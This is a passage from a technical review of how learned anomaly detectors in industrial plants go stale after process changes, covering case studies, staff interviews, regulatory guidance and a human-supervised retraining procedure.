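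However, the model follows a lasting attack in the same way. If an attacker suddenly lowers the level from 500 to 470 mm, the first forecast is about 30 mm too high and sets off an alarm. After that, the average error is 6 mm, and 2.3% of readings raise an alarm, compared with 50% for the fixed band. An attacker who lowered the level slowly could avoid the first alarm too.

Network traffic also doesn't show whether anyone approved a new setpoint, so authorised changes can set off alarms too.

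### Ship motors after a change to the cooling

The most detailed evidence comes from ships. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (Tveten and Stakkeland, 2025) uses a combined 162 years of measurements from 45 electric motors on 15 ships. Its detector forecasts the temperature of a motor's windings from the motor's power, speed, torque and cooling, and checks for readings well above the forecast. Stakkeland works for ABB, an electrical equipment company.

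While turning an earlier version of the detector into a product, the developers noticed that temperatures on several ships had suddenly shifted. In their example, the residuals averaged zero before the shift and then settled at about −7 °C. The developers later traced the shifts to maintenance work that had changed how the motors were cooled, so the model no longer described the motors even though they were healthy.

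Tveten and Stakkeland left the model as it was and subtracted a correction from each residual:

ẽ(t) = e(t) − b(t)

Here e(t) is the original residual and b(t) is the estimated offset. They tried two ways of estimating b(t). The first is a running average of past residuals with a half-life of eight hours. The second sets b(t) to the average of 400 one-minute residuals once a test detects drift. The test multiplies the average residual over the last one to seven days by the square root of the number of readings, so a small offset counts as drift only if it lasts.

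Both methods leave out the most recent four hours of data so that they don't adapt to a developing fault. The team based this choice on what they knew about the motors. The one real overheating fault they analysed took about two hours to reach failure, and they counted a change as drift only if it lasted more than a day.

They then added 1,000 simulated overheating faults to the recorded data. In the real shifts the motors ran cooler, so the team also reversed the shifts to see what warmer motors would do. The table compares the uncorrected detector with the running average and with a simple alarm at 130 °C:

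| Motors after the change | Detector | False alarms | Faults missed | Typical warning before failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooler, as on the ships | No correction | 4 | 68 | 48 minutes |
| | Running average | 4 | 30 | 56 minutes |
| | 130 °C limit | 0 | 0 | 15 minutes |
| Warmer, simulated | No correction | 189 | 58 | 49 minutes |
| | Running average | 4 | 95 | 42 minutes |
| | 130 °C limit | 1 | 0 | 15 minutes |

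The 189 false alarms, nearly three a year for each motor, came from the reversed shifts. The real shifts caused no extra false alarms, so anyone watching the alarm count would not have noticed that the model was out of date. Under those real shifts, the uncorrected detector missed more than twice as many faults as the corrected one and took a median of 82 minutes to detect a fault, compared with 73.

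The detector's score starts to grow only when a residual exceeds 15 °C. With an offset of −7 °C, the windings must be more than 22 °C hotter than they should be before the score starts to grow. At the simulated heating rate of 0.62 °C a minute, the extra 7 °C takes about 11 minutes, which is consistent with the delay.

On the warmer motors, the corrected detector missed 95 faults, while the uncorrected one missed 58. The stale model had been underestimating the temperature, so readings were already partway to the alarm threshold when a fault began. This made the uncorrected detector more likely to catch real faults and to raise false alarms.

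The 130 °C limit scored perfectly because of how the team simulated the faults. Every fault heats the motor to 145 °C, where it fails. Heating from 130 °C to 145 °C takes 24 minutes, and the sensor lags the hot spot by at most 17 minutes, so the sensor reading always crosses the limit before the motor fails. Tveten and Stakkeland point out that nobody could have set the limit so low without detailed records of past operation. They suggest using the limit alongside the learned detector, which gives earlier warning.

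The simulated faults also suited the corrected detector. The team took the faults' heating rate from a real near-worst-case fault and used the same kind of case to choose the detector's settings. The detector's running average, like the tank's, would hide a slow enough fault. The residual would stay below 15 °C if the windings warmed by less than about 1 °C an hour, whereas in the simulated faults they warmed by 37 °C an hour.

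Tveten and Stakkeland add, from impression rather than a survey, that retraining on a fixed schedule is arguably the most common approach in practice, although drift researchers give it little attention.

### A product change on a moulding machine

Factory staff often change the process on purpose. Engineers at the Japanese automation company Omron group these changes under "4M" (man, machine, material and method). *Proposal of Concept Drift Detection in Factory Automation (FA) Domain* (Kawanoue, 2024) describes one such change on an injection moulding machine, which presses molten plastic into a mould. The paper is a vendor's account, and Omron sells a controller with a similar anomaly detector.

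The machine made 113 parts of one type and then 223 of another. The detector, trained on the first type, worked as intended until the changeover. From the 114th part onwards, its score stayed above the threshold, so the alarm was always on and could no longer identify defective parts. According to Kawanoue, production continued for a long time without defect detection because no one could tell at the time whether the detector needed retraining.

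A separate model for each product would avoid this, but most such machines make more than ten products, and Kawanoue considers that many models too much work to maintain. He instead added one model that uses variables affected by the product type but not by defects. The program multiplies the two models' scores and takes the square root. A result above 0.550 indicates a possible defect, and a result above 0.570 indicates a change of product.

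The new program identified all 223 parts of the second type and classified 112 of the 113 earlier parts correctly. The old detector had also flagged every part of the second type, so the improvement there is that the new program gives the right explanation. It still can't find defects in the second product until someone retrains it.

Combining the scores also causes errors because the product model's score varied between 0.45 and 0.55 while the machine was making the first product. If a defective part scores 0.60 on the defect model, the combined score can range from 0.52, which is too low for an alarm, to 0.57, which the program classifies as a change of product. Kawanoue attributes the one misclassified part to this variation and says that the two scores need adjusting before the program combines them.

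One changeover on one machine is little evidence for the method, and there may be an easier solution. The detector did not receive the machine's injection settings, which staff change for each product. Passing it those settings would identify a planned changeover without any statistics. A statistical test would still be useful for changes that nobody enters, such as a batch of plastic that flows differently.

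Such tests can also be wrong. Shi and colleagues warn that their own diagnosis could delay a necessary detector update or trigger an unnecessary one, and they recommend a controlled comparison before anyone changes a working system.

### What staff say about alarms

Learned detectors are less common in industry than in research. *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* (2024) reports on interviews with staff at companies of various sizes. Every participant used hand-written rules. Only two companies had developed their own AI models, and four others had bought one. By contrast, 80% of the industry papers the researchers found from the previous three years used self-developed AI.

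The hand-written rules had drawbacks too. They took a long time to set up, depended on personal judgement and could miss anomalies that nobody had foreseen. Three participants received an email for each possible anomaly and had begun to ignore them because so many were false alarms. All three used Dynatrace, a commercial product for monitoring software and servers, so their experience may differ from that of control-room staff at a plant.

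For *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) held 18 semi-structured interviews with people who protect industrial control systems, asking why they seldom use AI. Their earlier poster, *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, lists engineers, vendors and consultants among the interviewees. Participants described a common routine of setting up detection, diagnosing and responding to alarms, and later using the stored alarms to improve the rules.

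Many staff struggled more with what follows an alarm, particularly finding its cause, than with detection itself. A better detection score on a benchmark doesn't help with that. Reviewing stored alarms seems a natural time to notice that a detector is out of date, if someone compares the alarms with the dates of known changes.

Participants also mentioned limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology. Fung and colleagues recommend pilot projects in which staff can try a tool on their own plant and see how it reaches its results. A pilot would also show how many false alarms the tool raises there, though a short pilot might end before the plant changes.

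The same team's smaller survey, published with its 2024 experiments, gives more detail about false alarms. The team recruited seven people by email and LinkedIn, mostly security engineers, consultants and managers, but also a supervisor of unmanned vehicle operators. All seven had worked with rule-based detectors, and four with machine learning. Three complained of excessive false alarms, which led to "wild goose chases", and two said that alarms came with too little data or context to trace the cause.

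The questionnaire included a question about what was challenging or confusing about anomaly detectors, but none about changes to the process. The complaints therefore confirm that false alarms are a burden, but not that stale models cause them, since a badly chosen threshold would lead to the same complaint.

### Finding the manipulated sensor

Attribution methods are meant to supply the missing context by ranking sensors and actuators by how much each contributed to an alarm. The simplest method ranks the device with the largest forecast error first. Others change the inputs slightly and measure how the model's output changes, or calculate that effect from the model's internals.

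Earlier results had looked promising. Kravchik and Shabtai reported that, for eight of ten attacks on SWaT, the manipulated device was among the few with the largest errors. Another team had success with two attacks. Fung and colleagues tested the idea on 156 manipulations from SWaT, WADI and a Tennessee Eastman simulation. They used three neural networks and two statistical detectors, one of them the forecasting method from the water-plant study. The table shows how often ranking by error at the moment of the alarm put the manipulated device near the top:

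| Detector | First place | Top five | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from each variable's own past | 8% | 23% | 35% |
| PASAD, another method that treats variables separately | 18% | 33% | 47% |
| Convolutional network | 39% | 57% | 68% |
| Gated recurrent network | 30% | 63% | 72% |
| LSTM network | 24% | 55% | 66% |

Even with the best network, the top-ranked device was the wrong one in six out of ten detected cases. The more complex attribution methods did no better when the alarm was raised, and usually did worse.

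Much of the difficulty in identifying the manipulated device comes from timing. In one SWaT attack, the intruder falsified a chemical sensor, which caused the reverse-osmosis stage to shut down. One network raised the alarm more than 100 seconds later, after many other readings had changed in response. Very early alarms were also a problem, because the 50 readings that the network used were still mostly normal. When Fung and colleagues chose a window that began exactly with the attack, the elaborate attribution methods improved considerably. For the gated recurrent network, the best of these methods, LEMNA, ranked the manipulated device about 8% of the way down the list on average, compared with 24% at the moment of the alarm.

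During a real attack, nobody knows when it started, but an investigator can try different time windows afterwards on data from the historian. Attribution worked about as well on attacks that the networks had missed. Fung and colleagues therefore suggest using it for later investigation as well as for live alarms. Combining several methods gave the best results, particularly 25 to 50 seconds after an alarm. Small manipulations and manipulations of on/off devices such as valves remained hard to trace.

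A wrong name at the top of the list could mislead the person judging an alarm. Suppose an intruder falsifies the tank's level signal, the controller speeds up the pump in response, and the list puts the pump first. A technician who learns that a colleague serviced the pump that morning might dismiss the alarm. It is safer to use the list to decide where to look than to treat it as a diagnosis.

The seven survey participants rated sample lists from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). A list of ten devices averaged 4.29 if it left out the manipulated device in 5% of attacks, 2.86 if it did so in 20%, and 1.57 if it did so in 40%. Showing all 34 devices averaged 2.43. Ranking by error with the LSTM network on SWaT left out the manipulated device in roughly 40% of attacks, so on these ratings, showing every device would be more useful than that list. The combined method came closer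 to the 20% rate. With only seven participants, small differences between the scores mean little.

Fung and colleagues applied attribution only to attacks, so their results don't show whether it would lead an engineer to a harmless change, such as a recalibrated sensor or a bigger tank.

### Changes that staff did not know about

Attackers have recently made hidden changes to working water systems. According to a guest column in Water Online (2026), CISA updated a warning on 22 July to say that intruders were using the vendors' own engineering software to steal controller project files and manipulate control logic. Later that month, attackers struck more than 30 facilities in Minnesota. In Braham, a town of 1,700 people, they disabled the computerised controls and temporarily shut down the well and treatment plant.

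CISA's Matthew Rogers warned on 18 August that attackers were modifying project files to turn off alarms, in ways that plant operators might not immediately notice, according to *Water utilities make water, not packets* in the trade publication Control. This account is second-hand and doesn't identify the plants or describe what happened there.

A learned detector might not detect such a change either. If an intruder removes the tank's high-level alarm, the level, flows and pump speed stay the same, so the process data look normal. The detector could still raise an alarm if the water later rose too high, provided the detector ran independently of the altered controller and received true readings. Finding the change before then would require comparing the controller's current program with an approved copy.

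No public report appears to document an unreported change that misled a learned attack detector at a working plant. The ship motor case is similar in that the developers discovered the maintenance work from their data, but their detector was meant to detect overheating and was still in development. On the moulding machine, a learned detector in effect stopped working after a change, but it was meant to detect defects rather than attacks, and the staff presumably knew which product they were making.

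The lack of published cases is weak evidence that such failures are rare. Plant owners have little reason to report a missed attack or a detector that their staff switched off. If a stale detector misses an attack that does no obvious damage, the owner may never find out. Even published studies leave out details. Han and colleagues don't name the grid company, and Kawanoue withholds the names of the machine's variables as confidential.

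Interviews could fill part of this gap, although people may forget failures or prefer not to discuss them. So far, researchers have mostly asked about other things. For *Exploiting user-centred design to secure industrial control systems*, Nunes, Kayan and colleagues interviewed security experts to make machine-learning tools more likely to be used in real plants. For *Cybersecurity Practices in Industrial Automation and Control Systems* (2026), researchers held three focus groups with 11 people from Croatian companies that build control systems. The main questions covered owners' security requirements, monitoring, technical measures, legislation and who is responsible after an incident, but not who tells a detector's maintainers when the process changes.

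## Guidance and rules on retraining and human supervision

### The joint guidance of December 2025

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* contains the most direct official advice on stale models. CISA published it on 3 December 2025 with the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and seven other bodies from North America, Europe and New Zealand. It mainly covers machine learning, large language models and AI agents, but plant owners may also apply it to statistical methods such as the tank's control chart.

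CISA and ASD's ACSC list model drift among the known risks of AI in plants, noting that changes to the production process can affect a model's performance. They list alarm errors separately, because false alarms distract operators and can lead them to make further mistakes. Owners should therefore know a system's ratio of false to true alarms, which was also Axelsson's concern.

Much of the advice is about monitoring. Owners should log the inputs and outputs of every AI component and give each AI system its own identity in the logs. With an adaptive detector, they could then check whether a technician or a program accepted new data as normal. In the agencies' example, a control chart is used to detect outliers in the output of a maintenance model. The choice of what to chart matters, because on the ships where maintenance work had changed the motors' cooling, a chart of the residuals would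 have shown the 7 °C drop, while a chart of false alarms would have stayed flat.

Owners should also maintain a "known good state", or thresholds for safe behaviour, so that they know when to restore a system from a backup. They have to update this state when the plant changes. If engineers install a tank with twice the floor area, restoring last year's backup would bring back a model that uses the old area.

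The agencies recommend different levels of human control depending on what the AI does. Staff can pass its recommendations through the plant's existing change procedure if it only gives advice, but the agencies want points at which a person has to intervene if it updates control logic. They also suggest training staff to check AI output by other means, including their own senses. For example, a technician who doubts the tank's level signal could go and look at the water.

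Before deployment, owners should test a system on equipment built for testing, then on realistic systems outside production. They should then keep validating it and refining it with new data. The agencies also warn about data poisoning, in which an attacker contaminates the training data. Frequent updates increase this risk if nobody checks the data, since even a small share of attack readings can badly weaken some detectors.

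The agencies don't set a retraining interval or say who should approve new data. They ask each plant's owner to define the roles of data owners, model developers and users.

The guidance also recommends thresholds for falling back to non-AI systems. For the 500 mm tank, the owner could switch to fixed limits and a mass-balance check if the detector raises 30 false alarms a day. A similar threshold for missed attacks is nearly impossible to set, because a plant has too few known attacks to measure how many the detector misses. An attacker could trigger the fallback by causing false alarms, so the simpler checks have to work well on their own.

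All of this guidance is voluntary, and the agencies report no tests of the steps they recommend. BP, Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks contributed, and all except BP sell security products. These vendors know how detectors behave at working sites, but they also benefit if more owners buy detectors. The agencies still tell owners to consider first whether an established technology would meet their needs. In June 2026, the guidance on the Australian government's website showed no revision.

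### Management of change in the US process-safety rule

In the United States, 29 CFR 1910.119, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR), already requires plants that handle dangerous chemicals to manage changes. The rule applies to processes with more than a set quantity of certain toxic, reactive or flammable substances. It wouldn't cover the 500 mm tank if the tank held only water, but the owner could follow the same procedure voluntarily.

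Under paragraph (l), an employer needs a written procedure that addresses five things before any change:

- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- modifications to the operating procedures
- the time period needed for the change
- who has to authorise it

Before the process restarts, the employer must also inform and train the people who operate it, as well as maintenance and contract employees whose job tasks the change will affect. A contract analyst who maintains a detector might qualify, because a new setpoint can make the detector out of date. But the rule dates from 1992 and doesn't mention learned models, so an employer could easily leave the analyst out.

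A setpoint change may not need a ticket. According to a non-binding appendix, operators must have the flexibility to adjust a process within its established limits, and only operation outside those limits needs review and approval. If the tank's permitted range is 400 to 600 mm, an operator could raise the setpoint to 515 mm without a ticket and cause 96 false alarms a day. However, the same appendix classifies new operating conditions that improve yield or quality as changes in process technology, so a permanent new setpoint might need a ticket.

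The appendix is clearer about other causes of drift. It lists revised computer programs, altered alarms and temporary modifications, such as a maintenance bypass, as changes. Employers should set a time limit for temporary changes, which otherwise tend to become permanent.

### Why an exempt replacement can still shift the data

The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. Suppose the tank has one level sensor for the controller and another for the detector, both specified to be accurate within 10 mm. The detector's old sensor read 4 mm too low, and its replacement reads 6 mm too high. Both meet the specification, so the swap is exempt, but it raises the readings by 10 mm. This shift of one standard deviation is enough to cause about 33 false alarms a day.

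If staff replace the controller's sensor instead, its readings still average 500 mm because the controller adjusts the water level until they do, but the actual level is now 10 mm lower. A detector that used only this sensor would miss the change.

An exempt replacement can also upset the mass balance. At a flow of 60 litres a minute, a new flow meter accurate to 0.5% may be off by 0.3 litres a minute, three times the meter error in the earlier mass-balance example.

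The swap may still be on record. Employers must document every inspection and test of equipment, including sensors, with the date, the name of the person who did it and a serial number or other identifier. If the detector's maintainers can see these records, they could use a new serial number to work out when and why the readings shifted. The rule also requires employers to certify once a year that their operating procedures are current. An owner could review the detector at the same time, but a single setpoint change can make the detector stale within minutes, and the next review could be up to a year away.

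### How Microsoft's product learns a baseline

Microsoft Defender for IoT monitors network traffic in industrial plants. It does this with a monitoring device that Microsoft calls an OT sensor, although it doesn't measure the process. Microsoft's *Create a learned baseline of OT alerts* describes three stages:

- In learning mode, which normally lasts two to six weeks, the device records which machines are on the network, which protocols they use and which files they regularly exchange. It already raises alerts about malware and some other problems, but not about departures from the baseline.
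- In dynamic mode, it checks the baseline for each type of alert separately and gradually starts to report departures. If traffic changes significantly, it may extend learning for some types.
- In operational mode, it raises all types of alert.

Staff have to end learning mode manually. In an older version of these instructions, Microsoft said that it ended automatically once new traffic declined, and that any regularly detected activity becomes part of the baseline. The baseline could therefore include the activity of an intruder who was already active on the network. Six weeks is also too short to include the tank's annual cleaning unless the installation is in May.

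Devices that appear later get their own seven-day learning period. An intruder's laptop might get one too, although the other alert types still work and staff could notice the laptop in the device inventory.

After learning, staff decide what to do with each alert. Microsoft distinguishes three ways of dealing with one:

| Action | Effect when the same traffic returns | Microsoft's example |
|---|---|---|
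| Close | A new alert | A fully investigated alert |
| Learn | No alert, because the traffic is now in the baseline | New firmware after standard maintenance |
| Mute | No alert, but the traffic stays outside the baseline | A controller's new mode that staff found acceptable |

Microsoft's *End learning mode after you create a baseline* recommends that staff keep using "Learn" after learning mode ends to keep the baseline up to date. Unlike with the actuator list in DAICS, staff can also reverse a decision by "unlearning" an alert.

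According to Microsoft's *View and manage alerts on your OT sensor*, administrators and security analysts can "learn" alerts one at a time or several at once. Learning an alert means accepting the traffic that triggered it. The instructions don't require a change ticket or a second approver. The product groups similar violations into one alert and displays only the first ten, with the rest in a downloadable file. Staff could therefore accept traffic without reviewing all of it.

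The product learns traffic patterns, so it may not detect some changes to the process. If the operator's workstation regularly sends setpoints to the tank's controller, a command for 515 mm could look like ordinary traffic no matter who typed it.

In 2024, Microsoft described rules for ignoring alerts during maintenance. The product did not display or log the ignored alerts, so an attack during maintenance might have left no alerts to review afterwards. The 2025 instructions no longer mention these rules.

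### What CIP-015 asks of US grid companies

Many US grid companies will have to monitor their internal networks under CIP-015-1, a standard written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), whose approval makes NERC standards binding in the United States, approved it in June 2025. It takes effect for the more important control centres on 1 October 2028, according to *Internal Network Security Monitoring*, a presentation by Texas RE, the regional body for Texas. Other covered systems have two more years.

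NERC's *CIP-015-1* requires a company to collect data on network activity, detect anomalous activity and evaluate it to decide what to do. The company must also protect the data from tampering and keep the data on anomalous activity at least until it has dealt with that activity.

FERC originally asked for standards that address the need for companies to develop baselines of their network traffic. NERC made the baseline optional, and its *Consideration of Comments* (2024) confirms that the requirement doesn't prescribe one. A documented baseline is just one way a company can show that it complies, so the standard has no rule for updating or retraining a baseline.

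NERC's *Technical Rationale* (2025), which is not binding, explains that "anomalous" means unexpected, undesired, unusual or undetermined traffic. Companies may use learned anomaly detection, but signatures of known attacks are also acceptable. The document predicts many false alarms until staff have tuned the system.

Some guidance describes switching alerts off and on in step with operations as a sign of a mature system. For example, a company could suppress some or all alerts during turbine maintenance and control-system upgrades. This spares staff many false alarms, but an attacker could hide a change during an upgrade. It would be safer to record the alerts in a separate queue and compare them with the planned work afterwards.

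The retention rule could also make it harder to correct a model trained on attack traffic. Companies don't have to keep data unrelated to anomalous activity. If the monitoring system misclassifies an attack as normal traffic, the company may delete the data before anyone discovers the error, and then can't remove the attack from the training data and retrain.

NERC's board adopted CIP-015-2, the successor to CIP-015-1, on 17 June 2026, according to the *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026) by IESO, Ontario's grid operator. The new version also covers systems that control electronic and physical access, but keeps the same three steps of collecting, detecting and evaluating. By August, the security company Dragos had reported FERC's approval in a blog post, *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2*. Both versions concern network activity, so neither requires a company to check whether a model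 of the physical process is out of date.

### One setpoint change from ticket to rollback

These sources describe most of a human-supervised procedure for updating a detector. The 500 mm tank example shows how the parts could be combined.

An engineer files a ticket to raise the setpoint permanently to 515 mm at 10:00 on Monday, and the plant sends a copy to the detector's maintainers. Before the change, the maintainers write down what they expect. The readings should average 515 mm with the same spread as before, and the mass balance should hold. The old alarm band, 470 to 530 mm, should produce about 96 alarms a day, nearly all at the upper limit.

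**Checking alarms against the ticket.** On Monday the maintainers compare the alarms with this forecast. If an intruder lowers the level by 30 mm, to 485 mm, the alarm rate stays the same, but the alarms occur at the lower limit. The first such alarm comes after about 15 minutes on average and contradicts the forecast.

An intruder could also use the ticket as cover and raise the setpoint to 530 mm. Half of all readings would then cause an alarm, far more than forecast. A setpoint of 516 mm would cause about 116 alarms a day, which is harder to notice because it is close to the ordinary variation around 96. So the maintainers should also compare the setpoint stored in the controller with the one on the ticket.

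The maintainers quarantine the new readings for two weeks, storing them separately and not training on them. Meanwhile, they can use a provisional band of 485 to 545 mm, which they calculate from the ticket instead of the unchecked data. This brings false alarms back to about four a day. A neural network usually can't be adjusted this way, so its maintainers would keep the old model running and group the expected alarms under the ticket.

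After two weeks without unexplained alarms, the maintainers refit the detector on the new readings and the stored data from the annual cleaning, with a separate band for each. They then test it by replaying two days of cleaning data, which should cause about eight false alarms rather than 2,880.

Maintainers test the new model on old attacks, which they first have to adjust to the new setpoint of 515 mm. In the original recording, the attack lowered the level from 500 to 470 mm. The new model's band would flag 93% of those readings because they are now 45 mm below normal. For a fair test, the maintainers move the attack to 485 mm, which keeps the original 30 mm drop, and the band should flag about half of the readings. If the model fails and they change its settings, they need a different set of attacks for the final test.

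Someone who didn't do the retraining compares the results with the ticket and approves the new model. The maintainers keep the old model and both sets of training data. If an investigator later finds an attack in the two weeks of new readings, the maintainers can return to the provisional band, delete the attack period from the data and retrain. Returning to the original model would bring back the 96 false alarms a day.

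The evidence for these steps is uneven:

| Step | Source of the step | Published tests |
|---|---|---|
| Change ticket | US process-safety rule | None known of its effect on a detector |
| Forecast of readings and alarms | An extension of the rule's "technical basis" | None known |
| Alarms checked against the ticket | An extension of Microsoft's advice to learn alerts after standard maintenance | None known, though analysts at the Chinese grid company traced shifts to real events |
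| Quarantine | Shi and colleagues | A one-hour delay, with little average benefit from the updates |
| Tests on old attacks and modes | CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend validation but specify neither | Common in research, but not known as a condition for approving a retrained model |
| Approval by a person | The process-safety rule, for plant changes | Human labels cut false alarms at the grid company, but nobody tested wrong approvals |
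| Rollback | The agencies' known good state and Microsoft's "unlearn" | None known for attack detectors on process data |

No published trial appears to cover the whole procedure. Most of the steps are ordinary engineering practice and probably do little harm, but nobody has measured how many attacks they would keep out of the training data.

### Reviewers who approve by habit

The reviewers may be too busy to review anything properly, which is a serious objection to this procedure. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, 96 alarms take eight hours, so reviewers could easily get into the habit of accepting them all without looking.

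Microsoft warns that too many identical alerts could cause a team to miss vital ones, but gives no figures. *Describe the processes to fine-tune and create a baseline for an OT sensor*, a Microsoft training unit, calls for staff to sort alerts every day during learning mode. In interviews, some staff admitted that they had begun to ignore alarm emails. It is therefore plausible that reviewers of learned detectors approve by habit, but none of this shows how often they do. Some alerts may not get a decision at all, because Microsoft's product automatically closes a new alert if the same traffic doesn't return within 90 days.

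The objection is strongest when people judge alarms one by one. Suppose a plant makes 50 changes a year across its tanks, and each causes 96 alarms a day during a two-week quarantine, for a total of about 67,000 alarms a year. If reviewers judge each change as a whole, they make 50 decisions, or about one a week, and can compare each change with a written forecast. They still have to review alarms that don't fit the forecast, but there should be far fewer of those.

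Each decision then matters more, because one careless approval could let two weeks of contaminated data into the model. An owner could test the reviewers by occasionally giving them a ticket that doesn't match the readings, which would soon reveal anyone who approves everything.

If the reviewer approves everything, the procedure is similar to automatic updating, but it still has some value because the plant keeps the two-week delay, the log and the old model. However, managers may drop other safeguards, such as the mass-balance check, because they think someone is checking the data.

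Unreported changes are harder to handle because there is no ticket or forecast. The alarms continue until someone finds the cause, and operators will want them to stop. One possible rule is to keep all unexplained data out of the training set until one person has written down the cause and another has confirmed it. This makes it harder for attack data to enter the training set, but the detector stays out of date until staff find out what changed.
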